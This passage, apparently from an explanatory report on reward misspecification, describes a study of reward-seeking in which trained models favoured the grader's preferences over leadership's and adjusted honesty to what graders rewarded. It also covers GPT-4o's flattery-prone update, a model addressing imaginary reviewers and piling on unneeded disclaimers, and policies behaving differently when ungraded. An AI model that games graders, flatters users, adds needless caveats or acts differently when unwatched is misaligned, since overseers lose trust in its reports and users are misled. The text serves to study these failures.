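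Reinforcement learning may also make a policy care about grading itself, beyond any particular error. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested this at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI systems. They trained two copies of a model on artificial documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain style of code and the company's leadership wants the opposite style. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The measure is

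$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader wants the style}) - \text{rate}(\text{leadership wants the style})$$

where each rate is how often that copy uses the style. If the first copy uses it 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 points in favour of the grader. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap.

In a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, the gap grew from early to late versions. Later versions were also more likely to adjust how honest they were based on what they believed the grader rewarded. In a separate check, training an open model to cheat raised the gap on one style from 33 to 86 points.

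If a policy has learned to pursue the grader's approval, correcting one of the grader's errors may not help for long, since the policy would look for others. Højmark and colleagues add that even a perfect grader might not be enough, because such a policy could behave differently wherever it expected no grading. The o3 result does not show that poor rewards caused the trend, because all the versions came from one run and OpenAI did not repeat it with more accurate graders.

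### The missing comparison runs

Observations of real products include factors that experiments leave out. ChatGPT users had their own reasons for liking an answer, and by the third day after the release OpenAI could see a problem that its automated tests and a small trial had missed. Production training also lasts longer and covers more kinds of task than the experiments with 7-billion-parameter policies, so a model has more opportunities to learn behavior that a grader wrongly rewards.

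Most of these observations lack a second run that differs only in reward quality. For GPT-4o, this would be the same update without the thumbs-up signal. Such a run could cost as much as the original training, and a developer that has already withdrawn the faulty model has little commercial reason to pay for it.

Anthropic came closest to running a controlled comparison at no extra cost when it lost three days of training on Mythos Preview. It went back to an earlier version of the model, changed the tasks that had taught the bad habits and continued training from there. This gave it two continuations from the same starting point, one with the original rewards and one with the corrected rewards. Publishing how often each continuation addressed an imaginary reviewer or piled on disclaimers would have given a direct estimate of the correction's effect.
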